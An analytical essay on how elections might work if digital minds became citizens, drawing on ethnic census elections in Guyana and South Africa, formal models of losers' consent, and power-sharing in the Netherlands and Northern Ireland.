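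Officials counting digital citizens would face similar choices. Stored minds, like Lebanon's emigrants, are absent but might return. Emulations could count as human or digital, and one mind running on three computers could count as one citizen or three. Any of these decisions could move seats between parties, even if the minds couldn't vote. Schwitzgebel imagines someone creating a million duplicates the day before a census. The American House of Representatives has one seat for roughly every 760,000 residents, so the duplicates could account for more than one seat.

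It would help to settle the definitions early, before anyone knew which party they favoured, and to give the count to an agency that no party controls. The agency would also have to repeat the count often. Lebanon has used the same count for more than ninety years, but in the doubling example a count would be out of date much sooner, because digital citizens would grow from 1.3% of the electorate in month 24 to 45% eighteen months later.

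## Recognising an election that only counts group members

If nearly every human voted for one party and nearly every digital citizen for another, a census of the two groups would predict the next election better than any opinion poll. The political scientist Donald Horowitz described such contests, known as ethnic census elections, in *Ethnic Groups in Conflict* (1985). The result mainly reflects the size of each group because nearly everyone votes by group. The campaign may be free and the count honest, but hardly anyone is open to persuasion.

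### How an election turns into a census

An election that only counts group members usually starts with politicians looking for a majority. Donald Horowitz's *Structure and Strategy in Ethnic Conflict* argues that democratic competition gives them a reason to divide the electorate, and that ethnicity makes this easy. Once one group has its own party, members of other groups have a reason to want one too, and a mixed party can lose supporters on both sides.

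Swing voters become scarce when an election only counts group members. Jeremy Horowitz (2019), in *Ethnicity and the Swing Vote in Africa's Emerging Democracies*, argues from Kenyan evidence that people whose own group has a leader in the race are usually fairly sure who will serve them best, while people whose group has none are more open to changing their minds. If a biological human ran against an AI system, emulations, with no candidate of their own, might be the main swing voters.

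Rivals within a group may also compete by taking harder positions, which political scientists call outbidding. In Alvin Rabushka and Kenneth Shepsle's model in *Politics in Plural Societies* (1972), members of each group agree with one another, feel strongly, and want the opposite of what the other group wants. A mixed coalition can govern for a while by staying vague about the issues that divide it. Ambitious politicians outside the coalition then offer their own group something clearer and tougher, and the coalition's leaders must match it or lose their supporters. The coalition breaks up, and the larger group's party may change the rules to keep itself in power.

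Sri Lanka is the standard example. In 1956 S. W. R. D. Bandaranaike won an election by promising to make Sinhala the only official language. The governing party had already adopted the same policy to avoid losing Sinhala voters to him. The next year he agreed to concessions for Tamil speakers, but dropped them after protests by Buddhist monks and the party he had defeated.

Group voting doesn't automatically lead to outbidding, though. Suppose we rate electricity policies from 0 (data centres get none in a shortage) to 10 (they get the same priority as homes), and the typical human wants 3 while the typical digital citizen wants 8. A party that can win votes from both groups has a reason to choose a policy somewhere in between. If it can win only human votes, it will move towards 3, but it has no obvious reason to go on to 1 unless hardliners would otherwise not vote.

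Voters may also want a tough negotiator without wanting an extreme policy. Paul Mitchell, Geoffrey Evans and Brendan O'Leary argued in 2009 that this explained why the Democratic Unionists and Sinn Féin overtook more moderate rivals in Northern Ireland while softening their own positions. The two parties began governing together in 2007.

### Measuring a census election

The simplest sign is the share of each group that votes for its main party. Here are two possible elections among 600 humans and 400 digital citizens.

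| | Census | Competitive |
|---|---|---|
| Humans who vote for Party A | 95% | 55% |
| Digital citizens who vote for Party A | 5% | 50% |
| Result, A to B | 590–410 | 530–470 |
| Voters who switch from A to B after a bad term in office | 10 | 60 |
| Result after the bad term | 580–420 | 470–530 |
| Result if nobody switches but 300 digital citizens join | 605–695 | 680–620 |

In the competitive country, Party A loses office if it governs badly. In the census country, it survives a bad term but loses when the digital population grows. It would also lose there if human turnout fell below two-thirds while every digital citizen voted, even if nobody changed their mind.

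John Huber, in *Measuring Ethnic Voting* (2012), proposed measures that work with any number of groups and parties. They start from the electoral distance between two groups:

distance = √(½ × the sum of the squared differences between their party shares)

In the census election, the groups' support for each party differs by 0.90, so the distance is √(½ × (0.81 + 0.81)), or 0.90. In the competitive election, the distance is 0.05. Huber also proposes measures that account for group sizes. One is the average distance between the groups of two random voters. With 600 humans and 400 digital citizens, the two voters come from different groups 48% of the time, so the average is 0.43 in the census election and 0.02 in the competitive one. Another version is highest when there are two groups of equal size because, in theory, conflict is worst when a large minority faces a small majority.

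Huber's other two measures compare parties instead of groups, by looking at where each party's votes come from. The two approaches can disagree, for example, about two countries where nobody votes across the human/digital line, if one country has a single party per group and the other has each group divided evenly between two parties of its own.

| | One party per group | Two parties per group |
|---|---|---|
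| Group-based measure | 0.48 | 0.34 |
| Party-based measure | 0.48 | 0.48 |

The group-based measure falls because knowing that a voter is human is no longer enough to predict which human party they support. But every party still depends on a single group and now has rivals for that group's votes, so outbidding can occur. Belgium resembles the second column, since Flemish and French speakers each have several parties that get almost no votes from the other group. The party-based measure is therefore better for studying the risk of outbidding.

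Neither measure counts how many people change sides. Two election results can be identical even if 50 voters moved in each direction, so researchers would need to interview the same people after both elections. Without these interviews, researchers can take each group's party shares from the previous election and apply them to the latest turnout and population. If this predicts the new result almost exactly, the election was probably close to a census.

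### Guyana from 1953 to 2020

In 1953 the colony of British Guiana held its first election in which all adults could vote. The People's Progressive Party (PPP) won 18 of 24 seats with support from both main ethnic communities. Its leaders were Cheddi Jagan, who was of Indian descent, and Forbes Burnham, who was of African descent. Britain feared communism and suspended the constitution after 133 days. The two men split in 1955, and Burnham later led the People's National Congress (PNC). By 1961 most Indian Guyanese voted for the PPP and most African Guyanese for the PNC, and violence between the communities killed more than 150 people in 1964. A mixed electorate that began with human and digital citizens in the same party could likewise divide within two or three elections.

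| Election | PPP | PNC, alone or in alliance | Largest other party |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1964 | 46% | 41% | United Force, 12% |
| 1992 | 53% | 42% | Under 3% |
| 2006 | 55% | 34% | Alliance for Change, 8% |
| 2011 | 49% | 41% | Alliance for Change, 10% |
| 2020 | 51% | 47% (with the Alliance for Change) | Under 1% |
| 2025 | 55% | 18% | We Invest in Nationhood, 25% |

The table leaves out the elections from 1968 to 1985 because the PNC government rigged them. *The Future of Ethnic Politics* (Ramkarran, 2025) gives the official figures, which show the PNC's share rising from 56% to 79%. These figures make it look as if ethnic voting was disappearing, but when Guyana held a fair election in 1992, the PNC's share was within two points of its 1964 share.

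The population figures don't quite fit a census, despite that stability. Indian Guyanese fell from about 49% of the population in 1991 to 40% in 2012, while the PPP's vote barely changed between 1992 and 2020. The party must have been winning support from other people, probably including many of the fifth of Guyanese who have mixed ancestry and the tenth who are Indigenous. The EU Election Observation Mission's *Guyana 2025 Final Report* notes that parties regarded Indigenous voters as pivotal, which fits the Kenyan argument about groups without their own candidate. One village leader told the observers that a community had to follow the government to get projects.

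### The break in 2025

We Invest in Nationhood (WIN), led by the wealthy Indian Guyanese gold trader Azruddin Mohamed, was three months old when Guyana voted on 1 September 2025. Khalea Robertson reports in *Guyana's Irfaan Ali Wins Reelection as Country Navigates Oil Boom* that the party drew support from young and poorer voters. It came second nationally and won Region 10, an old stronghold of the PNC's alliance, APNU, so many African Guyanese seem to have voted for a party led by an Indian Guyanese.

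We can't tell exactly how many voters switched to WIN. APNU won about 78,000 votes, roughly 140,000 fewer than it had won in 2020 together with the Alliance for Change. WIN won about 109,000. Even if every WIN vote came from that old alliance, about 31,000 of the lost votes must have gone elsewhere or not been cast. *Civic Creativity*, an opinion piece in the state-owned Guyana Chronicle, claims that most of the 68,000 voters APNU lost in Region 4, which includes the capital, switched to WIN. But WIN won only 41,607 votes there, so at most 61% of them can have done so.

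The commentator Ron Cheong stresses that a party can also collapse because its supporters disengage. Official turnout fell from over 70% to 58%, but this exaggerates the change because the electoral register had grown by almost 100,000 names and includes many people who live abroad. The number of valid votes fell by only about 5%. Some APNU supporters may have stayed at home, but unless large numbers of new voters replaced them, most of the shift must have come from voters switching parties.

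It is also unclear whether the PPP gained African Guyanese votes, because its increase could have come from mixed and Indigenous voters. Ramkarran (2025) argues in *Congratulations!* that African Guyanese voters are the only possible source, though he acknowledges that no polling confirms this. The government also had the advantages of office. The EU observers found that it opened many public projects before the vote, and that recipients of its cash grants reported calls urging them to support the PPP.

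Polling-station results could narrow the range of answers. The Guyana Chronicle's *President Ali has achieved what no previous president did* reports that Port Mourant is almost 98% Indian, so its results closely reflect how Indian Guyanese there voted. But Indian Guyanese in such a uniform place may vote differently from those in mixed areas.

Earlier experience suggests the change may not last. In 2006 some PNC supporters moved to the Alliance for Change, a party with leaders from several ethnic groups, but by 2011 the PNC had recovered its usual share. The Alliance for Change won no seats in 2025. According to Kaieteur News' opinion column *WIN cannot break the PPP/C's political stranglehold* (2026), it probably won't be clear before the 2030 election whether WIN is also a one-off. WIN also depends heavily on Mohamed, who faces an American extradition request and has been in custody since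 30 October 2026 on a separate cybercrime charge, according to The Rio Times' *Guyana Rally Demands Opposition Chief Freed* (2026).

Group voting had shaped Guyana's elections for more than sixty years, yet a new party broke up the losing side's voting bloc in three months. Those voters gave up little by leaving a party that was unlikely to win, while the PPP's supporters would have risked their hold on government by leaving theirs. If the same happened between humans and digital citizens, the smaller group might abandon its party first, and the larger group's party would face a divided opposition.

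### Identity or information in South Africa

In 1994, in South Africa's first election open to all races, the African National Congress (ANC) won 63% of the vote. Most Black voters and very few white voters supported it, and many commentators described this election and later ones as a racial census.

In *Explaining South Africa's "Racial Census"* (2006), Karen Ferree asked why people voted this way. Voters might be expressing a racial identity, as fans do when they wear a team's colours. They might be judging policies and performance, and reaching different conclusions because apartheid had left them living very different lives. Or they might know few details about the parties and use race as a clue to whom each one would serve. Her analysis of surveys gave little support to the first explanation. Voters' beliefs about whether a party served all races or only some predicted their votes better.

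The evidence isn't conclusive, because a person who would never vote for a "white" party may justify this to an interviewer by saying the party only cares about white people. The largest opposition party, the Democratic Alliance, chose a Black leader in 2015, yet its vote fell slightly in the 2019 general election. This could mean that identity matters more than Ferree thought, or that one appointment wasn't enough to change the party's reputation, especially with the ANC working to preserve that reputation.

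In 2024 the ANC won 40% of the vote and lost its majority. The Democratic Alliance gained only about one point, while a new party led by the former president Jacob Zuma took nearly 15%, mostly from Black voters. Black South Africans had become less united, but few had switched to parties supported mainly by other racial groups. Huber's group-based measure would therefore fall much more than his party-based one.

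The two interpretations suggest different remedies. If voters use group membership as information, a mixed party could win them over by choosing leaders from both groups and building a record of helping both. If they vote to express who they are, better information won't change their votes, and the country may have to rely on guarantees that protect the smaller group even when it loses. Jeffrey Conroy-Krutz reported in 2013 that Ugandans relied less on candidates' ethnicity when they knew more about the candidates. A similar experiment could help to choose between the remedies. Researchers could describe a digital candidate to human voters, add the candidate's voting record on hospitals and wages, and see whether support changed.

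### Does ethnic voting harm democracy?

Houle (2018), in *Does ethnic voting harm democracy?*, examined 58 democracies between 1992 and 2015. Those with high ethnic voting tended to become less democratic over time relative to the others, while ethnic and religious diversity had little effect. Houle suggests that ethnic voting makes losing more harmful, encourages parties to compete through more extreme ethnic appeals, and makes results more predictable, which gives permanent losers less reason to respect the rules. Democratic decline could also increase ethnic voting, since people may turn to their own group when courts and officials stop treating everyone equally.

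Felix Bergstein (2025), in *Effects of Ethnic Voting and Inequality on Democracy*, combined Houle's data with measures of inequality between ethnic groups. He expected ethnic voting to do the most harm where this inequality was high, but found that it might help democracy there. One possible reason is that an ethnic party gives a poor group a peaceful way to press its claims. Bergstein wrote the article as a bachelor's student and describes the result as not very robust, so it is a weak reason to welcome census elections between rich humans and poor digital citizens. It is a better reason to hesitate before banning a digital party, because its supporters would still have their grievances after the ban.

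### What would carry over to digital citizens

An ethnic identity is useful to politicians partly because people can see it and can't easily change it. Chandra (2006), in *What Is Ethnic Identity and Does It Matter?*, defines ethnic identities by attributes associated with descent, and argues that visibility and resistance to change are among the few properties they share. A digital citizen's identity would be extremely hard to change. A copy of a digital mind would also be digital, and there would be no children of mixed marriages to blur the line. A human might become digital through emulation, but nobody knows how to move a digital mind into a human body.

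It is less certain that voters could tell human and digital citizens apart. The difference would be obvious in a meeting room, but a voter reading messages online might not know whether a human or a digital citizen had written them. Parties could still identify digital citizens if the electoral register listed them separately or gave data centres as their addresses.

A clear boundary helps ethnic parties only if voters expect it to determine who benefits. *Identity and Agency* (McClelland, 2020), a study of Latvia and Bosnia, argues that such parties are more likely where ethnicity separates insiders from outsiders clearly enough for voters to expect benefits from policy. Digital citizens would at first have nothing like the PNC's decades of local branches and family loyalties, although AI systems trained in similar ways might already agree on many issues. A party could make up for its lack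 of history by controlling something digital citizens needed, such as cheap hosting.

That would be a form of patronage, in which politicians reward supporters with jobs, money or services. Patronage could be easier to target at humans or digital citizens than at a particular ethnic group, because humans and digital citizens have such different needs. A new road or clinic in a mixed town serves every ethnic group there, whereas a subsidy for computing hardware would go mostly to digital citizens and a larger budget for nurses would mostly benefit humans. A government could therefore reward its own side without naming either group in its budget. To detect this, auditors could compare what each group received before and after a change of government, allowing for differences in need.

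## Testing whether the losing side would accept defeat

The more a government can do for its own side, the more the other side suffers by losing an election. In a census election between humans and digital citizens, the losers would also have little hope of winning the next one. Democracy depends on losers' consent, the willingness of the defeated side to accept the result and keep to the rules. We therefore need to know why losers consent and when they might stop.

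### Democracy as a bargain

The political scientist Adam Przeworski, in *Minimalist Conception of Democracy* (1999), imagines a country that chooses its government by tossing a coin. The winners take office and most of what there is to share, and must toss the coin again when their term ends. The losers could fight, but if they have a good enough chance of winning a later toss, they do better by waiting. The winners could refuse to toss again, but that might provoke a revolt. Democracy lasts as long as both sides expect to gain more by obeying the result than by fighting.

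Suppose that being in government is worth 10 points a term to a group and being in opposition is worth 2. The group values each term at 90% of the one before it (a discount factor of 0.9), and expects resistance to be worth 40 points in total, after allowing for the risk of failure. If the group has just lost, and its chance of winning each later election is p, then

value of accepting = 2 + (0.9 + 0.9² + 0.9³ + …) × (10p + 2(1 − p)) = 2 + 9 × (2 + 8p) = 20 + 72p

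If the group has an even chance of winning each election, accepting defeat is worth 56 and resisting is worth 40, so it waits. If its chance is only 5%, accepting is worth 23.6, so it resists. The two options are equal when 20 + 72p = 40, where p is the chance of winning, which gives a threshold of about 28%. A census election could push a group below this threshold even if its members believed in democracy as much as before.

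A country can lower the threshold by making defeat less costly, for example by protecting the losers' property and their access to electricity.

| Value of a term in opposition | Value of accepting with a 5% chance of winning | Chance of winning needed to accept |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 23.6 | 0.28 |
| 3 | 33.2 | 0.16 |
| 4 | 42.7 | None |

These figures assume that a win is still worth 10. If the protection reduces what winners get, so that a win falls to 9 when a loss rises to 3, the threshold is 0.19 instead of 0.16.

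Protecting losers also makes it safer for a government to hold an election. A group in office that expects only a 5% chance of winning each later election can expect a total of 31.6 if it keeps to the rules: 10 now, plus an average of 2.4 from each of nine later elections. If cancelling elections is worth 40, it will cancel them. If protections raise the value of a loss to 4, keeping to the rules is worth 48.7, so the group will hold the election even though it expects to lose.

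Przeworski's figures on real democracies fit this account. Democracies were more likely to fall when one party held over two-thirds of the seats in the legislature, and lasted longest when the head of government changed every two to five years. But income mattered much more. When he wrote, no democracy had fallen in a country with an income per person above $6,055 (in 1985 dollars). In *Democracy as an equilibrium* (2005), he explains that people in rich countries have too much to lose by turning against democracy. A country full of digital workers might have enormous total output, but if most of those workers earned only enough to cover their running costs, they would have little to lose.

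### Dissatisfaction is not rebellion

We can't observe how much each group would gain from resisting defeat, so most researchers ask losers about their attitudes. Christopher Anderson and four colleagues compared 18 older democracies with 15 post-Communist countries, using surveys from 1999–2000. According to PRIO's summary of their 2005 book, *Losers' Consent*, losers were less supportive of the political system than winners on every measure. Defeat also had a stronger effect in the newer democracies, where losers had less experience of it. A country that had just admitted digital voters might resemble a new democracy in this respect, since neither group would have seen the other lose power and hand it over.

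Election losers are modestly less satisfied with democracy than winners, and the gap lasts for years. *When You Win, Nothing Hurts* (Loveless, 2021) used answers from 161,489 people after 92 elections in 27 European countries. Winners rated their satisfaction with democracy about 0.6 points higher than losers on a scale from 0 to 10, or about 0.4 points higher after controls for other influences, such as opinions of the economy. The difference was still there four and a half years after an election.

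Dawson (2026), in *The development of the winner-loser gap*, combined 1.24 million survey responses from 92 democracies and found that the gap has also grown, from 5.5% of the satisfaction scale in 1995 to 10.3% in 2024, mostly because losers became less satisfied. He attributes about 27% of the increase (range 15% to 47%) to weaker democratic institutions. Courts and civil liberties protect people who lose elections, so weakening them is like lowering the value of a loss in the example. His method can't rule out the effects of other changes over the same period, and the trend differed between countries. In the United States, for instance, both winners and losers became less satisfied.

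None of this shows that losers want to overthrow anything. In the ECPS interview *Professor Przeworski*, Przeworski says that as much as half the population is always dissatisfied with what democracy produces.

Winning or losing an election affects people's support for democratic rules much less than it affects their satisfaction. *Winners’ Restraint or Affective Majoritarianism?* (Tomic, Ferrer and colleagues, 2026) covers 35 elections in 30 countries. On a five-point scale, winners were 0.19 points more satisfied than losers who had voted for parties of similar size. But the two groups differed by only 0.06 points both on whether the majority should prevail even over minority rights and on whether a strong leader who bends the rules is good. Among the people who most disliked rival parties, the satisfaction gap was about 0.5 points, but the gaps on these two questions were no wider.

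New Zealand provided a natural experiment in 2017. The National Party had won the most seats and expected to stay in government, but a smaller party chose to govern with Labour while a survey was under way. National voters interviewed after the announcement were 0.30 points less satisfied with democracy than those interviewed before it, but just as committed to minority rights and legal limits on leaders. Labour voters, who had unexpectedly won, became more willing to accept a leader who bends the rules. A democracy with human and digital voters would therefore need to monitor whether the winning side still supports limits on leaders, as well as whether the losing side accepts defeat.

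Answers to direct questions about accepting a result are less reassuring. Blais, Bol and Plescia (2026), in *What Electoral Outcomes Foster Electoral Consent and Dissent?*, showed 5,370 Germans five imaginary election results each. Respondents rated 55% of the results below the midpoint of an acceptability scale, and said they would probably join a protest against 23% of them. Green supporters' average rating fell from 5.5 out of 10 when the far-right AfD was not in government to 2.5 when it was. AfD supporters' average rating fell only from 5.0 to 4.4 when the Greens were in government.

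Respondents who called a result unacceptable may only have disliked it, and peaceful protest is a normal part of democracy. A computer also assembled the governments at random, so some were unlikely coalitions. Still, the performance of a respondent's most disliked party predicted their reaction better than the performance of their favourite. If the same were true in a mixed electorate, people who strongly disliked a digital party might protest if it entered government, even if their own party had done well.

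People who refuse to accept defeat often claim fraud. On 6 January 2021, supporters of Donald Trump stormed the Capitol after he falsely claimed to have won the presidential election. But very few of the about 74 million people who had voted for him took part. *Explaining partisan gaps in satisfaction with democracy after contentious elections*, based on a panel survey of that election, found no partisan gap in ratings of democracy among losers who considered elections fair and trusted both the electoral system and the news media. People who are less angry may find it easier to believe the count, so this doesn't prove that trust prevents anger.

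Voters would more easily suspect fraud in a mixed electorate. Humans might wonder whether one digital mind had registered a thousand times, and digital citizens might wonder whether officials had woken every stored voter. Auditors would have to settle both questions without revealing how anyone had voted.

### Losing again and again

A permanent minority is a group that loses nearly every vote that matters to it and has no realistic prospect of winning. Studies of repeated defeat are the closest evidence we have on how its members might react. Researchers who followed the same Dutch voters through the elections of 2006, 2010 and 2012 found that losing twice in a row reduced trust in political institutions by 2% to 7%, compared with losing only the first time. The second loss had no additional effect on satisfaction with democracy. Repeated losers did not necessarily trust institutions less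 than people who had lost only the latest election, so part of the effect may come from how recent the defeat was.

Past victories seem to make defeat easier to accept. Curini, Jou and Memoli (2012), in *Satisfaction with democracy and the winner/loser debate*, found that current losers were less dissatisfied with democracy if they had won before. Digital citizens would have no past victories at their first elections.

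Two defeats in the Netherlands are also milder than permanent exclusion, because Dutch governments are coalitions, parties often move in and out of them, and voters can change parties. Tomic and colleagues suggest that winners may respect democratic rules because they expect to lose some day and will then need protection from the new majority. They point out that this works only if people believe that winners and losers could change places. We therefore can't infer from the small effects in existing surveys how winners would behave if they never expected to lose, or how losers would behave if they had given up hope of ever winning.

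### Is it unfair to lose every time?

A group may accept defeat only because it is too weak to resist. If the winners in the example could crush any revolt, resistance might be worth only 15 points to the losers. The losers would then accept defeat even with no chance of ever winning, because accepting is worth at least 20. Their country would be peaceful, but they might still have a justified complaint.

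Thomas Christiano argues in *The Constitution of Equality* (2008) that democracy has authority because it publicly treats people as equals when they disagree about how to run the society they share. If one group always loses, he argues, that society reflects only the majority's interests, and the losers have reason to doubt that their interests count equally. This can happen even if the majority respects everyone's basic rights.

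Arash Abizadeh argues in *Counter-Majoritarian Democracy* (2021) that a voter's power depends partly on how many other people will vote the same way. Two citizens can therefore have equal votes but very unequal power if one belongs to a group that is always outnumbered. He concludes that limits on majority rule can make a democracy more equal in such cases.

Defenders of majority rule can reply that frequent defeat is not in itself unfair. Someone who wants to ban all cars will lose every vote on it because hardly anyone agrees. Letting that person win occasionally would mean overruling almost everyone else, who also have a claim to equal treatment.

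This reply is convincing when the losers are few and the stakes are ordinary. If ten digital citizens in an electorate of 1,000 lose 99 votes out of 100 on airports and parks, they have won about as often as their share of the electorate would predict. But if 400 digital citizens lose all 100 votes to a bloc of 600 humans, they make up 40% of the electorate and decide nothing. Even ten citizens have a serious complaint about a single defeat if the vote was on whether to delete them.

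The reply also assumes that the majority came about fairly. If a party made a million copies for the election, the humans who lost to them could object to how the electorate was formed, even though the copies had done nothing wrong.

### Humans outvoted, or digital citizens outvoted

The calculation above used the same chance of winning at every election, but in a mixed electorate that chance could change as the digital population grew. We can compare four losing groups using the same values for winning, losing and resisting.

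| Losing side | Its expected chance of winning | Value of accepting |
|---|---|---|
| Humans facing rapid digital growth | 50% at the next election, then half as much each time | 26.5 |
| Humans protected by a cap on digital growth | 50% every time | 56 |
| A digital minority that expects to grow | None for three elections, then 50% every time | 46.2 |
| A digital minority under a strict cap | 5% every time | 23.6 |

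Resistance is worth 40, so the humans facing rapid growth would resist despite having a 50% chance of winning the next election. The growing digital minority would accept three certain defeats because it expected to do better later. A cap on copying would reverse both results, because humans would then have a reason to wait and digital citizens would no longer have one. Under a cap, digital citizens would need human allies who could help them win, or protections that made losing tolerable. These protections help only if the losers expect them to last, which is why some countries guarantee minorities a veto or a share of office.

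The two sides would not gain equally from resisting, though. Przeworski thinks voting encourages obedience partly because it shows who would probably win a fight. If everyone is equally strong and well armed, the side with more votes would have more fighters. He adds that votes stop showing this once war becomes professional and technical. A hundred million digital voters might live in buildings guarded by human soldiers, or just 10,000 might run the power grid or the army's drones. In either case, the election result would be a poor guide to which side could impose its will.

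Control of the army can tempt a government to stay in office after losing an election. Fearon, a political scientist, modelled this problem and found that a ruling faction with an army may prefer to fight, but that democracy can work again if the party system gives that faction a chance to return to office later. Humans would probably control the army and the police at first, which is another reason to worry more about a human government refusing to leave than about a digital revolt.

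Digital citizens' dependence on hardware would also affect whether the losing side accepted defeat. A digital minority would gain little by resisting if its opponents could cut off its electricity. Humans outvoted by digital citizens could refuse to accept defeat and shut down data centres, as long as they could do so without closing their own hospitals and banks. As humans came to rely on digital workers, a shutdown would harm them more. The most dangerous period might be when humans could still win a confrontation but expected to lose that ability soon.

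A revolt also needs enough participants to remove a ruler. In *Self-Enforcing Democracy*, citizens struggle to coordinate because each sees only part of how the government is performing. Digital citizens could share information quickly, and copies might predict one another's decisions. This would make it riskier for a human government to cheat them, but it might also frighten humans into acting first.

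Some losers would leave instead of fighting. If moving abroad were worth 45 points to a group, it would prefer leaving to resistance, and would stay only if its chance of winning were at least 0.35. A digital citizen could move over a network in minutes if another country offered hardware and the current host released all the citizen's data, but would be trapped if a company could legally keep that data. Humans move more slowly and leave behind homes and relatives, so leaving would be easier for rich or young humans than for most others.

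Patience can make either waiting or fighting more attractive. Suppose a group that resists loses 10 points immediately and has a 50% chance of holding power forever, but gets nothing if it fails. At a discount factor of 0.9, resistance is worth 40, as before. For a group that expects to live for centuries and has a discount factor of 0.99, the threshold for accepting defeat rises from 0.28 to 0.37, because the 10 points are small compared with the value of permanent power. But a digital citizen that thinks ten times faster than a human might experience a four-year term as forty years. It could be less willing to wait for the next election or to start a long struggle.

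Surveys could ask human and digital voters how likely they think their side is to win at least one of the next three elections, what they expect to lose if it doesn't, and whether they would support a leader who refused to leave office. Their answers would be more useful than ratings of satisfaction with democracy. A handover of power in a city that already let digital citizens vote would be an even better test, because the losing side would have to give up control of the budget, the police and the city's computer systems.

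## Sharing power between the groups by guarantee

A group that expects to lose nearly every election has more reason to accept the results if it keeps some power after each defeat. Under consociational power-sharing, the constitution guarantees each group a place in government, a veto, a proportional share of public jobs and money, and some self-rule. The Dutch political scientist Arend Lijphart developed the idea in the 1960s to explain why several deeply divided countries had stable democracies.

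### Lijphart's four devices

In the town where 60 poor Northerners can outvote 40 rich Southerners on everything, Lijphart would give the Southerners seats in government, even though the Northerners could govern without them. Either group could veto a decision that threatened its vital interests. Southerners would get about 40% of public jobs and spending, and each group would run its own schools. In *Majority rule versus democracy in deeply divided societies* (1977), Lijphart presents these arrangements as an alternative to majority rule and calls the veto a form of "negative minority rule".

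The devices work best together. A group with only a veto can stop a new tax but can't get a road built, while a group with ministers but no veto may lose every vote in cabinet.

Power-sharing has a mixed record in the eight classic cases that Wolff and Cordell list in *Power sharing*. Switzerland, Austria, the Netherlands and Belgium had long periods of stable democracy, while Lebanon, Cyprus, Fiji and Malaysia did not. The four successes are all in western Europe and became rich, and rich democracies rarely fall whatever their constitutions, so it is hard to know how much power-sharing contributed to their stability.

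### The Netherlands

In the 1950s Dutch Catholics, Protestants and socialists still kept largely apart and even read different newspapers. Lijphart argued in *The Politics of Accommodation* (1968) that democracy survived because the groups' leaders negotiated with one another and their followers accepted the results.

His main example was a 1917 settlement. Religious parties wanted the state to fund their schools on the same terms as public ones, while liberals and socialists wanted all men to have the vote. Each side could block the other's constitutional amendment, so the leaders combined both demands and added proportional representation. Afterwards, school funding depended on how many pupils enrolled, so no official had to decide who counted as a Catholic.

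But the Netherlands may have been an easy case, because its divisions were less aligned than Lijphart's theory implies. Religion cut across class, so the Catholic party had to satisfy both workers and employers. It could therefore govern with Labour, as it did for most of 1946 to 1958, or with the Liberals, as it did afterwards. The pillars, as the Dutch called these separate communities, were also less united than they seemed. Catholics were about 40% of the population, but their party won 32% of the vote in 1956, so roughly a fifth of them must have voted for someone else. The political scientist Hans Daalder added that Dutch leaders had bargained across religious lines for centuries, which suggests that they were following a habit as much as responding to a danger.

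No Dutch group had a majority. With three or four groups, today's opponents may need each other after the next election. An electorate with only a human bloc and a digital bloc would have no third group that could change sides, so it would depend much more on formal guarantees than the Dutch did.

### Northern Ireland before and after 1998

Northern Ireland had two main groups, and one of them was close to being a permanent minority. When the region got its own parliament in 1921, about two-thirds of its people were Protestants, most of them unionists who wanted to stay in the United Kingdom. Most Catholics were nationalists who wanted a united Ireland. The Ulster Unionist Party won every election and governed alone until 1972. The only law that nationalist members are usually credited with passing in that time was a 1931 act to protect wild birds.

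Civil rights protests in the late 1960s led to a crackdown and then to a conflict that killed about 3,500 people. Britain suspended the regional parliament in 1972. A power-sharing government took office in January 1974, but a strike by unionist workers brought it down in May.

The Good Friday Agreement of 1998 was another attempt at power-sharing. Members of the new Assembly register as unionist, nationalist or other (community designation). Under the current rules, the largest party nominates the First Minister and the largest party on the other side nominates a deputy with equal powers. If either resigns, both lose office. Most other ministries go to parties in proportion to their seats.

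Some decisions need cross-community support. This means either a majority of the members voting, including a majority of unionists and a majority of nationalists, or 60% of the members voting, including at least 40% of each group. A petition of concern extends this requirement to other decisions. According to *Petition of Concern*, a summary of the rules, a petition needs the signatures of 30 of the 90 members, from at least two parties.

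The 2022 election produced 37 unionists, 35 nationalists and 18 others. If everyone votes, 23 unionists can defeat a bill that the other 67 members support, because only 38% of unionists would be in favour. The 18 others can't do this even if they all vote together, because their votes count only towards the overall total.

### Collapses, vetoes and voters who choose neither side

Britain transferred power to the new institutions in December 1999. Northern Ireland has lacked a fully working executive for nearly ten of the 27 years since.

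| Period | Immediate cause |
|---|---|
| February to May 2000 | A dispute over disarming the Irish Republican Army (IRA) |
| One day each in August and September 2001 | Britain suspended the institutions to allow more time to settle the same dispute |
| October 2002 to May 2007 | Allegations that the IRA was spying on the government |
| January 2017 to January 2020 | Sinn Féin, the largest nationalist party, withdrew after a scandal over heating subsidies |
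| February 2022 to February 2024 | The Democratic Unionist Party (DUP) withdrew over trade rules introduced after Brexit |

A guarantee of joint government gives either partner the power to end that government. The Independent's *Stormont leaders ‘prioritising division over delivery’ two years in* (2026) notes that each of Stormont's two largest parties has caused one of its recent collapses.

Large-scale violence did not return during these gaps, which is encouraging but makes it harder to credit the peace to an executive that was often absent. The British government could keep services running, whereas a country of human and digital citizens might have no outside authority that both groups would accept as a substitute.

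Parties have also used the veto on questions that have little to do with protecting a community. In 2015 the Assembly supported same-sex marriage by 53 votes to 52, but a DUP petition defeated the motion. Reforms passed in London in 2022 were meant to make petitions a last resort and exclude motions with no legal effect. Yet agendaNi's *Unionists veto EU observer status motion* (2026) reports that in January 2026 a petition defeated a motion asking for observer status in the European Parliament. The Assembly had not yet put the reforms into its own rules, according to *O’Toole* (2026), a statement by the SDLP, the nationalist party that leads the opposition. A committee later drafted the rules, but the Northern Ireland Assembly's *Assembly Committee on Procedures Brings Forward New Procedures on Petitions of Concern* notes that these also need cross-community approval.

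Many voters don't fit the two official identities. In 1998, 33% of people told the Northern Ireland Life and Times survey that they were neither unionist nor nationalist. That share peaked at 50% in 2018. By 2024 it had fallen to 35%, while the share calling themselves nationalist had risen from 19% in 2020 to 30% (Hayward and Rosher, 2025). In the 2025 survey, 34% chose neither, 31% unionist and 29% nationalist (ARK, 2025). Power-sharing evidently didn't stop people from rejecting both labels, but the trend reversed after Brexit revived the argument about a united Ireland. Friendships across the divide haven't transformed party politics either, although nearly 79% of respondents to a 2026 survey said they had them (Slugger O'Toole, 2026).

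The executive restored in 2024 was still in office in autumn 2026, led by Michelle O'Neill of Sinn Féin, the first nationalist First Minister. In October the three main unionist parties backed a motion of no confidence in her for joining a protest against a Protestant parade. According to the Irish Times' *Three unionist parties back motion of no confidence in Michelle O’Neill* (2026), such a motion also needs the support of a majority of nationalists, most of whom belong to her party. The rules that protect her also let unionists, who once governed alone, block laws now that they have lost their majority. Humans who expect to be outnumbered one day might support guarantees for a digital minority because the same guarantees would later protect them.

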